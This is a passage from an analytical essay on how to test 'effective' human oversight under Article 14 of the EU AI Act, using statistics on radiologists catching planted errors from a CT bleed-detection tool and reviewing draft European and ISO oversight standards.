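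Article 14 plausibly requires that handover be possible, since overseers must be able to stop the system in a safe state and decide not to use it. It also plausibly requires that they be able to detect errors, since point (a) refers to detecting anomalies and the power to override would be of little use to someone who couldn't tell when to use it. Requiring synergy would go further than the text, which aims to prevent or minimise risks and doesn't compare the results with those of an unaided person. That requirement would also be hard to meet in practice. In the pooled experiments, humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and In-Mind concludes that the combination rarely beats even the AI alone.

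The text better fits a more modest requirement, that the system should carry less risk with the overseer than without her. Error detection doesn't guarantee this, because an overseer can catch most wrong outputs and still add more errors than she removes. Unless the errors she removes are much worse, it is hard to call that minimising risk. The word "minimise" supports this requirement, but Article 14 doesn't state it explicitly.

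### The European standard is still a draft

Technical standards could make the word "effectively" easier to test. In its request for such standards, the European Commission explains that they carry legal weight once their references appear in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a high-risk system that conforms to a standard meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so a finished standard could help the vendor of the CT tool but wouldn't create a presumption that the hospital had chosen suitable overseers and supported them.

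The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in EN 18229-1. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a page by the German engineering association VDE, still described that plan in February 2026. CEN and CENELEC have since split the work, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight, all still under development. The German standards institute DIN published the draft of Part 3, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

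The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Its table of contents, which DIN has published, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The draft also has clauses on concerns familiar in safety engineering: reaction time, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overload, and limits to the remaining risk when the deployer carries out the measures. A clause on remote biometric identification covers keeping reviewers independent of each other, which is a weak point of the two-person rule.

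One clause is headed "Testing for automation bias". Testing would go further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness of the bias. But the clause is less than a page long and could hardly contain a full protocol for hospitals, banks and recruiters.

The related international drafts provide at most parts of a test. ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on human oversight, and comments on its draft closed on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). ISO/IEC 24970, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists with a publication date of June 2027, covers logging, including records for monitoring and audit, but a log can't show which overrides were right. A third draft, ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers ways to verify and validate AI systems, including how their AI and non-AI components interact, according to ANSI's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It doesn't replace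 a test of the overseer because it covers only the system.

The European standards are late. The Council of the EU gives April 2025 as their original deadline and August 2026 as the second. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that some AI drafts could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. If the oversight draft skips the vote, a request in the enquiry for a stricter test will come too late for the first edition.

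The first AI Act standard to appear in the Official Journal, EN 18286, covers quality management. It supports a presumption of conformity with Article 17, not with Article 14, which covers human oversight, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply on their fixed dates whether or not the oversight standard is ready. Until it is, companies can use voluntary guidance, such as the human oversight guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025).

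Much of what "effective" means in practice may therefore depend on documents that few outsiders see. DIN sells the draft for at least €105.20. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

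### Fifty planted errors

A hospital can get evidence sooner by planting errors among ordinary outputs and counting how many the radiologist catches. This is faster than waiting for real errors, which are rare. If the CT tool misses a bleed in 1 of every 100 scans it leaves unflagged, someone would have to reread about 5,000 of those scans to find 50 real misses.

The hospital would have to use old scans whose outcomes it knows, and make sure that nobody acts on the new reports. If it hid the flag on a current patient's bleed, the patient might wait too long for treatment.

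Suppose she catches 30 of 50 planted errors. Her catch rate in the test is 60%, but another 50 would probably give a somewhat different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval, and one common version, the Wilson interval, is

(*c* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *c* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *c* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, it runs from about 46% to 72%. If the hospital had required a catch rate of at least 50%, this result wouldn't show that she meets it.

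The interval widens if several people share the test. Suppose five radiologists each see ten of the planted errors. Each radiologist's results tend to be similar because of her habits and training. With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the 50 results carry as much information as about 26 independent ones, and the interval runs from about 41% to 76%.

Proving that oversight meets a stricter standard takes more test cases. If the tool misses ten bleeds a month and the hospital wants fewer than one of them, on average, to get past the radiologists, their miss rate has to be below 10%. A radiologist who misses exactly 10% would catch *n* planted errors in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. A radiologist therefore has to catch 29 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that her miss rate is below 10%. If the hospital allows one miss, it needs 46 planted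 errors.

The 29-error test is short, but a radiologist whose true miss rate is only 5% has a 23% chance of passing it. With 200 planted errors and up to 12 misses allowed, her chance rises to about 80%, while someone who misses 10% is still unlikely to pass. If radiologists can retake the short test, one who misses 10% has about a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the hospital should report every attempt.

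The hospital also has to count wrong overrides, since a radiologist who rejected everything would catch all 50 planted errors. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and the radiologist catches 60% of its errors, her overrides introduce as many errors as they fix when she rejects about 3.2% of the correct outputs. To show that she stays below that limit, the hospital would need to see her accept a little over 90 correct outputs in a row. If her true catch rate is at the bottom of the interval, 46%, the limit falls to 2.4%.

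The time required is a fairly weak objection to this kind of test, at least for a task like reading scans. If ten radiologists each read 29 planted scans at five minutes a scan, the test uses about 24 hours of their combined time. Collecting suitable scans and establishing what they show would probably take longer.

### Why planted errors can mislead

A hospital can plant only the kinds of error it knows about, and it will know most about those its staff have already caught. Suppose the tool makes 60 plain errors and 40 subtle ones, and radiologists catch 90% of the plain errors and 15% of the subtle ones. They catch 54 plain errors and 6 subtle ones, so their true catch rate is 60%. If the hospital builds its test from those 60 caught errors, nine in ten will be plain, and the same radiologists will score 82.5%. The hospital can reduce this bias by taking cases from later scans, operations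 and independent rereading, which also reveal errors the radiologists missed.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. If a radiologist normally encounters one missed bleed a month and the hospital added 29 over three months, she would encounter 32 instead of 3. People search harder when errors are frequent, so the test may well overstate the share of errors she usually catches. She may also recognize an old scan as a test, for example because it came from a scanner the hospital no longer uses. But a planted error may be harder to find than a real one if the scan lacks the notes or the telephone call from the ward that would have made her suspicious. The hospital therefore can't assume that her test performance differs from her ordinary performance by a fixed amount.

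Watching people changes how they work, too. If the hospital criticises a radiologist for each planted error she misses but ignores her wrong overrides, she will probably override more readily. She will then catch more of the planted errors without getting any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and patients will get more needless alarms. She might also learn what sort of error the hospital usually plants and search less carefully for other sorts, or she might be more careful only until the test is over.

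The hospital can tell staff that they will be tested but not when, count both kinds of mistake, and keep individual results out of decisions on pay and promotion. It should also compare results on the planted errors with results on real errors discovered later. If radiologists catch 80% of the planted errors but only half of the real misses that later scans reveal, the second figure deserves more weight, even though it comes from fewer cases.

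### One result, three readers

A lawyer, an HCI researcher and a safety engineer could disagree about what it proves when an overseer catches 30 out of 50 errors.

The vendor's lawyer would begin with the system's technical documentation, which VDE notes must include an assessment of the oversight measures under the Act. The hospital's lawyer would want records showing whom the hospital assigned, what they learned and what authority they have. She could use the test as supporting evidence that the radiologist's role is real, which Uber failed to show about its reviewers in Amsterdam. But she couldn't say whether a 60% catch rate complies with the Act, because the Act sets no required rate. In a dispute about an asylum refusal, a lawyer might also need to show that somebody considered what the applicant said, which planted errors can't test.

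An HCI researcher would first want to know how many correct outputs the radiologist rejected, and how the department would have done without her. The researcher would then look for the causes of the 20 misses, such as a warning the radiologist never noticed. If a controlled comparison showed that a new screen raised the catch rate from 60% to 75% without increasing wrong overrides, many researchers would be satisfied that the screen helps, but the comparison wouldn't establish that a 75% catch rate is safe.

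The engineer would start with that last question. She would expect the hospital to have written down the required catch rate, the time limit and the working conditions before the test, and she would judge the result by the unfavourable end of the interval, where the radiologists miss 54% of the tool's errors. She would also object to a test at ten in the morning if the hospital relies on the same radiologists at four. Even if they passed under realistic conditions, she would want the hospital to keep collecting data, since the next software update could change which errors the tool makes.

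For a missed bleed, the engineer asks for the most demanding evidence, and a hospital that had it could answer most of the safety questions that the lawyer and the human-computer interaction researcher would ask. That evidence is less useful when people dispute whether a decision was correct. In those cases, the lawyer's preferred evidence, records of what the reviewer read, heard and changed, may be the best proof available.

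### When the test fails

A test can also be inconclusive. A result of 30 catches out of 50 doesn't settle whether oversight meets a required rate of 50%, so it makes sense to test more cases. The same result clearly falls short of a required rate of 90%, which is far above the confidence interval.

After a failure, the hospital should look for other causes before replacing the radiologist. If nearly everyone misses the same planted error, the screen or the training is the more likely cause, and if misses cluster at the end of the night shift, the hospital should review its rota. After making a change, it has to test again with different cases.

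The tool misses ten bleeds a month and human oversight catches 60% of them, so four get through, when the hospital had decided to accept fewer than one. To protect patients in the meantime, the hospital could add an independent second reader, stop the tool from moving unflagged scans down the worklist, limit it to certain hours or patients, or switch it off. A bad result could well trigger the hospital's duty under Article 26 to suspend a risky system.

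This gives organisations a motive not to test, because a hospital that never measures its oversight can more easily say it had no reason for concern. Regulators could remove the motive by treating the absence of a test as a failing in itself, at least for systems that can cause serious harm. Green's proposal that agencies show their oversight works before they use an algorithm would have a similar effect.

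The vendor might respond by improving the tool. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, recount that the expert group on AI that advised the Commission before it proposed the Act thought intensive testing could make up for a shortfall in human oversight. This view has some merit. If the vendor halves the tool's misses to five a month, the radiologists need to catch more than 80% of them, rather than more than 90%, so that fewer than one a month gets through.

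However, a better tool doesn't remove the duty in Article 14, which covers every high-risk system. If the vendor and its customers have tried better screens, more staff and narrower uses, and people still can't catch enough of the dangerous errors, the vendor has no good basis for claiming that anyone can effectively oversee the tool. It should withdraw the tool from that use, even if it has completed every item on the checklist.
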